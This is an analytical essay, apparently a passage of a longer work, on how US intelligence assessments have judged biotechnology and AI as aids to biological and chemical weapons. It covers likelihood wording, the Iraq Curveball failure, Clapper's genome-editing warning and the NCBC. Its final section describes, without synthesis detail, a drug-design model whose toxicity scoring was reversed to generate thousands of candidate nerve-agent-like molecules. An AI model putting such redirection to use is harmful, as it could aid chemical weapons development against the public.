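# US Intelligence Assessments of Artificial Intelligence and Biological Weapons

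## How US intelligence assessments are made and how to read them

Every year the US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified report on the main threats to the country, the Annual Threat Assessment (ATA). Since 2024 the ATA has addressed artificial intelligence that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. People who write about that danger often cite the view of "US intelligence", which can mean a sentence that all the agencies agreed on, a remark by their director at a hearing, or a report from a department whose main work is not intelligence. How much weight a statement deserves depends on which of these it is, and on a small set of terms for likelihood that analysts use more strictly than other people do.

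### The weapons, the people and the two kinds of AI

A biological weapon uses a microbe, a virus or a toxin made by a living thing to cause disease or poisoning. A chemical weapon poisons people with a toxic substance such as a nerve agent. Some biological agents spread from person to person, so they can harm people who were not exposed to the original release, and days often pass before anyone knows that an attack has taken place. Chemical agents do not multiply, and most act within minutes or hours. Toxins fit both categories, and the international treaties against both kinds of weapon cover them. Intelligence writers often group the two kinds as CBW (chemical and biological weapons) or under the wider term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), so readers cannot always tell which weapon a judgement concerns.

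Two kinds of AI are relevant to biological weapons. A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, answers questions and does tasks in many fields. The main worry is that it might give people with little training the explanations and corrections they would otherwise need from an expert. A biological AI tool learns from biological data, for example to predict or design proteins, and mainly helps people who already know the science. The two overlap, since a general-purpose model can run a biological tool for its user. For both kinds, the important question is how much uplift they provide, meaning the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with what the same person could do with other sources.

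Uplift affects capability, meaning what someone is able to do. An AI model that makes a weapon easier to build does not by itself make anyone want one. Analysts judge capability separately from intent because either can exist without the other and the evidence differs, such as laboratories and trained staff for capability and plans and private conversations for intent. The 2026 ATA (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) states that al-Qa'ida and ISIS still intend to attack the United States but that military operations have reduced their ability to do so. It concludes that the most likely attacker inside the United States is a lone offender.

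### Who speaks for US intelligence

The US intelligence community (IC) has eighteen member organisations, one of which, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates the rest. ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists only ODNI and the CIA as independent agencies. Nine members belong to the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The other seven belong to departments that mostly do other work. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, takes part only through its Office of Intelligence and Analysis and Coast Guard Intelligence. No health agency is on the list, so much of the government's knowledge about disease lies outside the IC.

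The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence, according to ODNI's *Leadership* page. Jay Clayton took up the post on 3 August 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton also took charge of AI policy at the White House two months later. The combination is awkward because the U.S. Intelligence Community states on its public website that it "does not make policy recommendations", yet its head now leads policy on a technology that its analysts have to assess.

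The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is responsible for drafting. ODNI dates the council's work to 1979. The council's most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate. A 2008 ODNI directive, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *A New DNI Directive on the National Intelligence Council*, defines these estimates as the "authoritative written judgments of the IC" (intelligence community). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, officials first circulate terms of reference, which set the main questions and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies review it, sometimes at great length, and the agency heads and the director then consider the result. Disagreement can appear as a "footnote"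 that gives another view. An undated CIA paper says any member has the right to dissent from all or part of an estimate, though the law requires alternative views only where the council considers them appropriate.

Less is public about how the ATA is produced. The foreword to the 2026 edition mentions only that the NIC worked with all parts of the IC and with the wider government.

Congress has required the report by law since December 2020, when it passed section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. The director must coordinate with the heads of the IC's members and send the report to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods related to its contents. If the committees ask, the director must testify in open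 session, and a closed session can follow immediately for anything that would expose those sources. The deadline has not been strictly kept, as the 2026 edition uses information up to 14 March.

The NIC, which will draft the next ATA, has lost much of its experience. ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). About 20 people had left the NIC or lost their posts there, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Palmer (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* that Clayton wants to return ODNI to its traditional coordinating work. Unless he refills the vacant NIC posts, the staff that produces the ATA due in February 2027 will be weaker than the staff that produced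 earlier editions.

### Likelihood, confidence and the word "could"

The rules for expressing uncertainty grew out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Analysts used terms of confidence in that estimate without explaining them, according to a history from the National Intelligence University, the IC's college. War followed in 2003, and the search for the weapons found none. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that requires reviews of intelligence products, including how they express uncertainty, and ODNI issued the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007.

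The present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has seven steps of likelihood and two sets of words for them.

| Likelihood | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
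| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain |

ODNI discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of likelihood terms, but the 2026 ATA uses "probably", "likely" and "almost certainly" on the same page. This does little harm because "probably" and "likely" cover the same range.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and reflects how much information the analysts have, how good it is, and how well they understand the topic. ODNI mentions confidence levels in the directive without defining them, but published estimates have usually explained three. High confidence means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means credible information that lacks quality or corroboration, and low confidence means scant or fragmentary information. An analyst can think an event very likely on poor evidence, or give it even odds on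 excellent evidence, as with the toss of a coin known to be fair. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep the two ideas separate.

The words "could", "may" and "might" are not in the table. ODNI does not ban them or assign them a probability, and they mean only that something is possible. They are appropriate for describing a capability when the decision to use it remains open. For example, the 2026 ATA says Iran had built space-launch vehicles that it "could use" to develop a long-range missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". But the same report says advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats" without giving a condition or a likelihood, so a reader learns only that the U.S. Intelligence Community did not rule out such threats.

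Three invented sentences about the same event bring out the difference:

- By 2030, AI models *could enable* a small group without scientific training to make a biological weapon.
- By 2030, AI models *probably will enable* a small group without scientific training to make a biological weapon.
- By 2030, AI models *almost certainly will enable* a small group without scientific training to make a biological weapon.

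An analyst who writes that AI "could enable" a group to make biological weapons by 2030 tells readers almost nothing about how likely that is. The wording fits a private estimate of 2 percent or 70 percent. The statement would not be wrong if no group had that ability by 2030, and the analyst could cite it as a warning if one did.

An analyst who writes "probably will enable" is giving the outcome a 55 to 80 percent chance, which leaves at least a one-in-five chance that it won't happen. A single miss therefore proves little, but out of a hundred such judgements, between 55 and 80 should come true, and a reviewer can count how many do.

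An analyst who writes "almost certainly will enable" is stating a probability of 95 to 99 percent and accepts being wrong at most one time in twenty, so a single miss counts heavily against the judgement. To write it in good faith, the analyst would want strong evidence about the models and about whether untrained people can turn instructions into working laboratory practice. Much of that practice is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing.

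Even the strongest of these sentences concerns only capability, so a warning about what AI will enable is not a forecast of an attack. To use invented figures, if there is a 95 percent chance that the ability exists, and a 10 percent chance that a group with that ability makes an attempt by 2030, the chance of an attempt is 9.5 percent, without accounting for whether it would succeed. The same arithmetic applies to real figures. "Enable" is also a loose word, because it can cover work the group could have done with textbooks and a search engine, in which case the model gave no uplift.

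Analysts may not follow the table closely. A critic who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for national security commentary, that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The critic added that analysts do write "likely" and "unlikely" but seldom consult the percentages. The ranges are therefore best read as what a word should mean, which may differ from what the analyst meant. Dhami (2018) also warns that because agencies build on one another's earlier reporting, a misunderstanding about uncertainty in one report can compound in the next. For example, a later writer might change "could" to "will" without any new evidence.

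### Four kinds of document

The ATA and the national estimates are coordinated judgements, and each sentence in them represents the position of the whole intelligence community (IC). An agency can also publish its own assessments. When the Defense Intelligence Agency does so, its analysts work under Directive 203 like everyone else in the IC, but the other 17 members have not endorsed the text and may disagree with it. A headline that attributes such a paper to "US intelligence" wrongly implies that they have endorsed it.

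Testimony is harder to attribute. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, presented that year's ATA to the House intelligence committee (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, Gabbard 2026). She told members that the briefing conveyed the IC's assessments and not her personal views, and most of it does match the report. But she also said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", a judgement found in neither the AI section nor the cyber section of the report, which goes no further than AI's potential to influence cyber operations. She also said that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, whereas the report gives a figure of at least $1 billion a year from such thefts and other financial crime. These additions may rest on agreed analysis that was not published. Outsiders cannot check, so it is safer to attribute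 such statements to the director than to the IC.

The confusion is most harmful with policy reports from a department that also contains an intelligence office. A paper from a policy or technical office at Homeland Security carries the same seal as one from the department's intelligence analysts. Its authors may have consulted those analysts and read classified work, but the IC did not coordinate the text. Directive 203 binds only IC members and any other unit that the president or the director has designated as one, so "likely" in such a paper means whatever its author intended. The IC does not recommend policy, so a document that recommends that Congress or an agency adopt new rules is probably not an intelligence assessment, even if intelligence analysts contributed to it.

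### What the public cannot see

Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, but little of that reaches the public. The 2026 ATA attributes its border figures to customs data and its count of armed conflicts to a research institute in Oslo. It gives no source for its judgements on chemical and biological weapons and records no dissent from them. An outsider cannot tell whether the agencies agreed readily or settled on wording weak enough for all of them to accept.

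Classified versions of assessments also exist. The NIC ended its 2026 foreword by offering further information "in a classified setting", and some of its assessments are never published. *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin's newsletter article on the council's history and prospects, gives a recent example. In March 2026 The Washington Post obtained and revealed a NIC report, previously unknown to the public, which concluded that even a large American assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's ruling establishment.

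Analysts may therefore have a view on AI and biological weapons even if an ATA doesn't mention the subject. They may keep that view classified because publishing it would expose a source. They may also think the danger is real but slow to develop, since the 2026 edition concentrates on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the coming year. Political priorities also influence the choice of topics. Gabbard told the House committee that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy.

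The silence is still weak evidence that the agencies had not agreed on a grave and near danger. Congress asked for an unclassified report and allowed a classified annex only to protect sources and methods, so agencies that had agreed on such a danger would have had a duty and an opportunity to mention it publicly, at least in a sentence. An official may reply that the classified record is more alarming. That may be true, but until the IC publishes its own judgement, the public has only that official's word for it.

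## Biotechnology as a threat in intelligence assessments, 2001 to 2021

Long before chatbots raised the concern, US officials warned that new technology would let more people make more dangerous biological weapons. In 1986 Douglas Feith, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the House intelligence committee that recent advances in biotechnology meant "new and better biological weapons" for any country willing to break the norm against them. *Anticipating emerging biotechnology threats* (Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley 2018), a critical study of such warnings, recounts that Feith also thought the new techniques were simple and quick to use.

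The intelligence agencies were more restrained in January 2001, when they answered the Senate intelligence committee's request for an unclassified report. The CIA's *The Biological Warfare Threat*, which several other agencies reviewed, said that a state or group seeking limited casualties and panic "probably could" assemble a crude device, because the materials were widely available. That judgement did not depend on any new technology.

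### The CIA's paper of 2003

The CIA's *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, an unclassified two-page paper dated 3 November 2003, is about engineered agents. The CIA's Strategic Assessments Group had asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene a panel of life scientists. The panellists came from outside government and met in January, according to OODA Loop's *CIA Says Experts See 'Darker Bioweapons Future'*. The CIA credited nearly every prediction to them, with phrases such as "panelists asserted" and "they say". The paper is therefore one agency's record of outside opinion rather than a judgement of the whole intelligence community.

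The panellists thought that some engineered agents could be worse than any known disease. They expected several new kinds "over the next decade and beyond", including agents built to evade the immune system and a "stealth" virus that would lie dormant in its victims until triggered. One panellist imagined an attack that left a large share of people in their forties with severe arthritis and hid its hostile origin. The CIA cited published experiments as evidence that some of the know-how already existed. Australian researchers had accidentally made the mousepox virus more virulent, and another team had built a poliovirus from scratch. The CIA named no state or group that was trying to turn these results into weapons.

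The panel's argument about detection has held up better. A nuclear weapons programme needs highly enriched uranium and distinctive equipment, which intelligence agencies can look for. A biological programme uses the same equipment and know-how as ordinary research, so the panellists doubted that traditional monitoring would find one. Most of them wanted a closer relationship between the government and biologists, and one proposed that scientists act as "a living sensor web", reporting worrying advances from conferences and university laboratories. The panellists also said that treatments to strengthen the body's general response to disease might work against many agents at once.

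The paper's effect is hard to judge. Officials described a biodefence research effort of up to $10 billion as a way to head off the "darker" future, according to Moguldom's *COVID-19*, an article on a business news site. But the government began that spending after the attacks of September 2001, so the paper can at most have helped to justify it. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found little evidence by 2018 that any particular state or terrorist group had used the new biotechnologies to make a weapon. This does not refute the panel's predictions, because the panel had said that such work would be hard to detect. Nobody can really score the predictions, since the panel gave no probabilities and its time frame, "the next decade and beyond", has no end date.

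### Iraq's mobile laboratories

CIA staff were divided over a much more concrete claim when the agency published that paper. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 had stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and that it had mobile plants for making them. Both statements were false. The fullest account is the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up in 2004. Its chairmen were Laurence Silberman, an appeals court judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

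The agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they judged that it might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres and filling bombs and missile warheads with agent. Analysts did not want to underestimate the programme again. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies had no reliable intelligence on whether production had resumed.

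Early in 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom US officials code-named "Curveball" seemed to fill the gap. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile units. That service questioned him and passed the results to the human intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had distributed almost 100 of his reports by September 2001. The wording of official assessments became more certain as the reports came in.

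| Date | Source of the statement | Wording on Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National Intelligence Estimate | "probably continuing work to develop and produce" agents |
| December 2000 | Special Intelligence Report | a single source "suggests" production, which "we cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, head of the CIA, to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
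| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | "has" biological weapons, with high confidence |

Iraq's old equipment and its incomplete accounts of past stocks contributed to the change, but the commissioners concluded that the mobile units were decisive, and the estimate relied mainly on Curveball for its information about those units.

There had been warnings about Curveball. The foreign service would not give US officials regular access to him and told them he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 found he spoke it very well and had a hangover. In 2001 the service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service, though inclined to believe much of what he said, wrote that parts of his behaviour were typical of people it "would normally assess as fabricators". Satellite images also showed a wall across the path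 he said the mobile units used.

Because Iraq had a long record of deceiving inspectors, analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure put up to fool American satellites. A CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker applied the same reasoning to the failure of UN inspectors to find any mobile plants: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". By that reasoning, no search could have counted against the claim that the plants existed, because even finding nothing was taken as confirmation.

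The supporting evidence was thin. The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", but apart from Curveball these were three people with one report each. One of them retracted his story in October 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate, but had not recalled his report, and analysts began using it again that July. The estimate also called Curveball "credible", by which the analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought it meant he was reliable.

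At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and backed by another source, and prevailed. A memorandum of the meeting played down the doubts and gave as one reason to believe Curveball that American contractors had replicated the design and that "it works". Even a working copy would have shown only that such a plant was possible. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later looked into the claim and concluded that there had been no replication, only drawings, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

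The doubts did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, Powell held up a vial of powder and said that this amount of a biological weapon could kill thousands. Accounts still differ on who failed to tell him about the doubts. A CIA division chief remembered raising the problem with Tenet and his deputy before the speech, but neither of them remembered it.

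After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Two trailers that the CIA had identified as probable mobile plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there, and he was abroad when the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened. By the end of October 2003, days before the date on *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, the CIA analysts investigating in Iraq had reported that his account was "all false". Their managers did not accept this until American officers questioned him in March 2004 and he could not explain the wall. The CIA formally withdrew his reports that May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, analysts who had urged the agency to admit its mistake lost their jobs.

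### What the commission blamed, and what changed

The commission told Bush that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" on Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. It considered the analysts' suspicion of Iraq reasonable, since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, but it faulted them for turning that hypothesis into a presumption. They came to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and they did not tell policymakers how little evidence they had. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors.

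The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles for the president each morning, had carried many pieces on Iraq's weapons. The commissioners also noticed that such repetition feels like confirmation, even if all the articles rest on one source. This circular sourcing can happen without any dishonesty by the analysts, since each article can accurately summarize the report behind it.

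The first fixes were to record-keeping. The Defense Intelligence Agency's collectors began reissuing a fabricator's reports with a warning or recall notice attached, so analysts no longer had to remember which ones were bad. The CIA's director was working on a similar system for all the agencies, but when the WMD Commission reported, the agencies still could not electronically trace which finished papers relied on which sources. The broader change came in 2007 with Directive 203's rules on sources.

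These reforms suit the Curveball case, in which particular reports were false and someone could have withdrawn them. They help less with forecasts about technology. When analysts reason from a published experiment to a future weapon, there may be no false report to recall, and the likely error is assuming that somebody will do what is possible. Analysts made a similar mistake in the 2002 estimate, when they took the fact that the plants Curveball described could work as evidence that Iraq had them.

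### Genome editing among the weapons of mass destruction

In February 2016 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress a written threat assessment that included genome editing in its chapter on weapons of mass destruction. Genome editing means changing the DNA of a living thing at chosen places. CRISPR, a method scientists adapted for the purpose in 2012, had made it faster and cheaper. The chapter's other entries covered North Korea's nuclear tests, Chinese and Russian missiles, chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq, and the nuclear agreement with Iran. Genome editing was the only entry without a named country or group.

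Clapper wrote that such research in countries with different "regulatory or ethical standards" from Western ones "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological agents or products. "Probably" describes only the chance that the risk will grow, and Clapper did not say how large the risk was or how much it would grow. He then made a weaker claim, that because the technology was cheap and widespread, its misuse "might lead to far-reaching economic and national security implications". He cited no incident, and added that researchers would probably keep having trouble getting the results they wanted, partly because of the technique's limits.

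The same assessment's entry on AI, in a different chapter, listed "advances in foreign weapon and intelligence systems" among the possible effects of AI but did not mention biology. The entry on genome editing did not mention AI. Clapper's spoken remarks on technology that day, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2016), covered connected devices and AI but not genome editing.

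Gizmodo's headline, *Spy Chief Calls Gene Editing a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, went further than Clapper, who had put the technique in a chapter on such weapons but had written only of a risk. Experts disagreed about the entry. Daniel Gerstein of the research organisation RAND shared the worry about a new pathogen but was also concerned about a catastrophic accident. The bioethicist Robert Klitzman said that an altered plague bacterium might resist existing treatments and so become a weapon of mass destruction. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, Sarah Chan, another bioethicist, replied that technology able to make diseases more dangerous had existed for decades, and called some of the fears "if not overblown, perhaps misdirected". In autumn 2016 the president's council of science advisers called for a new biodefence strategy to deal with technologies such as CRISPR.

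Chan's objection is a good one. If the danger was decades old, Clapper needed to explain what CRISPR had added to it, and his only answer in the text was that the technology was cheap, widespread and developing quickly. Those facts concern access to the tool, and the entry did not address how much more a hostile group could do with it.

Gronlund (2018), in *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare*, noted that genome editing was also in the 2017 assessment and wrote that the field was "now consistently deemed a danger" to national security. Two editions of one annual report are weak support for "consistently", since the same agencies produce both and can repeat a judgement without new evidence. Clapper had grouped technology with cyber threats, but the contents page of the *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence* (Coats 2017) lists "Emerging and Disruptive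 Technologies" as its own subject, separate from weapons of mass destruction.

ODNI also reused the text from Clapper's 2016 testimony on a web page, *Biological Warfare*. Clapper had written that "biological and chemical materials and technologies", almost always "dual use" (suited to both peaceful and hostile purposes), move easily in the global economy. The web page omits "and chemical" but otherwise keeps the sentence. It then repeats the sentence on genome editing, shortening "research in genome editing conducted by countries" to "research in genome editing by countries". A reader who found both texts might mistake one official warning for two. In 2021, *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*, an article in a US military journal, still quoted the 2016 sentence to show that the security establishment had begun to take biotechnology seriously.

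### Skill, organisation and the case for early warning

The most detailed criticism of this kind of warning comes from Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who quote Clapper's entry as an example. They argue that most discussion of CRISPR treats the technique as if it alone determined the threat. Information and equipment spread quickly, but in their view a weapon also depends on tacit knowledge and on an organisation that can hold a team together for years.

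Much of their evidence comes from ordinary science. Two cancer laboratories could not get the same results even after agreeing to use the same equipment and methods. The researchers had to work side by side to discover that one team stirred its cells gently while the other shook them hard. In 2016 a Chinese team announced a rival to CRISPR, but only 9 of 105 researchers in an online survey could make it work, and the team withdrew its paper the next year. Many laboratories order the materials for CRISPR itself but few publish results, and laboratories near the two leading American centres do better. This suggests that personal contact matters even when the instructions are public.

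Their main historical case is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had state funding and trained scientists. It set out to engineer a strain of the bacterium that causes tularemia, or rabbit fever, that would resist many antibiotics. Igor Domaradskij, a leading scientist in the programme, recalled that the team made several resistant strains, but they failed as weapons because they proved less virulent than the original in animal tests. Even with a good strain, a programme must also produce the agent in quantity, keep it alive and spread it effectively, and gene editing helps little with any of those tasks.

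One failed strain does not prove that such projects always fail, and Iraq's programme before 1991 is evidence that they can succeed. A much smaller state filled bombs and warheads with biological agents, while American analysts underestimated the programme about thirtyfold. But the Iraqi work had a government's support, and the agents Iraq declared, such as anthrax and botulinum toxin, were long established. The two cases therefore support the critics' view of lone attackers and small groups more than their view of states. Some of the government's analysts seem to have agreed. Vogel spoke with a group of senior US intelligence analysts and found them sceptical of any near-term weapons threat from CRISPR, especially from anyone other than a state. Clapper's published entry had not distinguished between states and other actors.

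Defenders of early warning reply that the past may be a poor guide. *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, argues that biology has become a form of engineering that now draws on computing and AI, among other fields. Studies of old weapons programmes and attacks may therefore miss what has changed. The CIA's 2003 panel had given another reason to warn early. If a biological programme looks like ordinary research, the first clear evidence of it may be an outbreak, and a warning at that point is of little use to vaccine developers.

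Automation could strengthen that reply. A machine that handles cells the same way every time would have removed the difference between the two cancer laboratories, and when a company sells a difficult step as a service, its customers don't have to learn it. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leave open whether gene editing reduces the need for tacit knowledge or creates a need for new kinds. They point out that making a technique reliable enough to use anywhere takes a great deal of work. The first attempt to build a synthetic yeast genome, for example, involved a dozen laboratories in five countries.

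The reply justifies warning before there is proof, but not warning vaguely. Clapper could have specified which steps in making a weapon had become easier because of CRISPR, for whom, and what evidence would show that the danger was growing or shrinking. Analysts could then have checked the judgement each year against what laboratories, companies and hostile groups could do.

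## 2022 to early 2024: a biosecurity centre and the first sentence on AI and chemical weapons

In March 2022 Congress gave one intelligence centre the lead on biological threats. That same month a small drug company briefed White House officials on an experiment in which its software had designed thousands of possible poisons overnight. The intelligence agencies' public annual report did not connect AI with chemical weapons until February 2024, and then only in half a sentence. The paragraph on biological weapons in that edition did not mention AI.

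### A centre for biological threats

The centre had existed for years under another name. In the intelligence reform law of December 2004, which also created the post of Director of National Intelligence, Congress told the president to set up a National Counter Proliferation Center within eighteen months to help stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Code's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*, which gives the law with its later amendments, shows that the clause on reporting referred to the WMD Commission, which was then still investigating the intelligence failure over Iraq. In 2010 Congress placed the centre inside ODNI and let ODNI's director appoint its head.

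Biology became a separate duty of the centre on 15 March 2022, two years into the Covid pandemic. In Public Law 117-103, Congress renamed the centre the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center (NCBC) and told it to lead the "integration and mission management" of all intelligence activities on biosecurity and foreign biological threats.

Integration means combining what different agencies know. A mission manager decides which questions matter most, looks for gaps in the answers and asks agencies to fill them. If an unusual disease broke out near a foreign military laboratory, satellite images might show ambulances at the gate, one agency might overhear worried telephone calls, and another might have a source in the local hospital. The NCBC's job would be to combine this information and spot gaps, for example if nobody had asked what the hospital was treating. Analysts in the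 agencies would probably still be the main people working out what had happened.

Congress changed its position on whether the centre should also analyse intelligence. The 2022 law made the centre's director the intelligence community's principal coordinator on biological threats and the principal adviser on them to the Director of National Intelligence. It listed the centre's duties as including "analyzing and integrating" intelligence, and coordinating collection and analysis. In December 2024 Congress struck out both references to analysis, according to the U.S. Code. It also changed "disseminating" to "overseeing the dissemination of" and altered several other verbs in the same way, shifting the centre from doing the work towards supervising it.

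That amendment came too late to affect the annual reports of 2023 and 2024, since the centre could lawfully analyse biological threats when the agencies wrote them. But the National Intelligence Council drafted the reports. In the foreword to the 2024 edition, the council credited its own senior officers, working with analysts across the intelligence community, and did not mention the centre. The centre may have contributed a great deal or nothing to the passages on biology.

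Neither of the two purposes that Congress gave the centre mentions AI, although the second would plainly cover a foreign biological threat that depended on AI. The centre and its director, Kathryn Brinsfield, seem to have said very little about AI in public. This is normal for an office whose readers hold security clearances and doesn't show what the staff thought, but it limits how far the centre can be cited as an authority. Its creation shows that Congress took foreign biological threats seriously after the pandemic, but is not evidence that analysts had found AI to be making those threats worse. Congress ordered the centre closed in December 2025.

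### The drug company's experiment

Public evidence about AI and chemical weapons came from outside government. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In 2020 the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, to talk about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Ekins, the company's chief executive, writes in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the idea had never occurred to anyone at the firm.

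The company's software invents molecules and scores each one. The score rises if other models predict that the molecule will act on a chosen target in the body, and falls if they predict that it will be poisonous, so the software tends to produce substances that might work as medicines. For the conference, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the firm, reversed part of the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised a molecule's score. They also steered the search towards substances resembling a well-known nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the run took less than six hours on a 2015 computer and produced about 40,000 molecules. Several were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the models predicted that some of those would be more toxic than the nerve agent.

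*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, says the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates the search then yields, but not that any particular candidate is toxic. The best sign that the software was finding real poisons is that its output included known weapons the team had left out of the training data. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the team had directed the search toward chemical relatives of those weapons.

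Ekins and Urbina made none of the molecules and did not check whether a chemist could make them. Every toxicity figure was a model's prediction, and such predictions are usually least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data, as many of these were. The figure of 40,000 counts the molecules that passed a threshold the team had chosen, and a stricter threshold would have given a smaller number without making the software any safer. Even if only one prediction in a thousand were right, the list would still contain 40 extremely toxic substances.

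The outside experts whom Scientific American interviewed disagreed about how much the experiment mattered, because a poison still has to be made into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who with Vogel had criticised the official warnings about gene editing, said past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, an expert in quantitative methods at Johns Hopkins University's cancer centre, thought that generating dangerous candidates so quickly could still shorten the process.

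Both can be right, because they concern different stages. AI may shorten the search for a candidate agent without making the agent easier to produce, store or spread. Attackers have long had known agents to choose from, so the search was probably not what held most of them back. A faster search could matter more to a state that had a working chemical weapons programme and wanted an agent unfamiliar to its enemies.

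The experiment also provides little evidence about how much a chatbot would help an untrained person. The people who ran it had years of experience with this kind of modelling, and they adapted software they had built themselves.

The experiment involved only chemicals, although the magazine's reporter referred several times to a "biological weapon" or "bioweapons". A nerve agent is a single small molecule, and a model can try to predict its effect from its structure. A pathogen's behaviour, however, depends on many genes, on the person it infects and on how it spreads to the next person. The company's software represented none of this, so its success with chemicals is hardly evidence about designing a disease.

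### How the result reached governments

Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the team's commentary before the authors submitted it to the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ekins recalled that the authors had already left out details of their approach and that the editor and reviewers cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal then released the piece by accident before telling the authors.

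Officials noticed at once. Ekins's slides list a session in March 2022 with the White House's science office and the National Security Council. In June the company spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It was then invited to a workshop in The Hague organised by the body that oversees the treaty against chemical weapons. The August entries are the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction) and a national laboratory. The slides also list a telephone call with the FBI, lectures or interviews involving the Department of Homeland Security, and a trip to Brazil in 2023 sponsored by the State Department.

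Neither ODNI nor the new biosecurity centre is on the list. Their absence proves little, because Ekins also mentions approaches from unnamed US government organisations, and parts of the FBI belong to the intelligence community. *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and *The Washington Post* also covered the experiment, so an analyst who worked on chemical weapons would very likely have heard of it.

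Most of these audiences make policy or enforce rules, and the team had proposals for them. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author at King's College London, told Scientific American that the work could be "a useful springboard for policy development". The team suggested screening people before they could use the riskiest models or data, and releasing tools through an interface that lets the owner limit what users can do. Unlike these proposals, an intelligence assessment requires an estimate of how likely an attack is, and the experiment offered no evidence about whether any government or group wanted to use such a tool.

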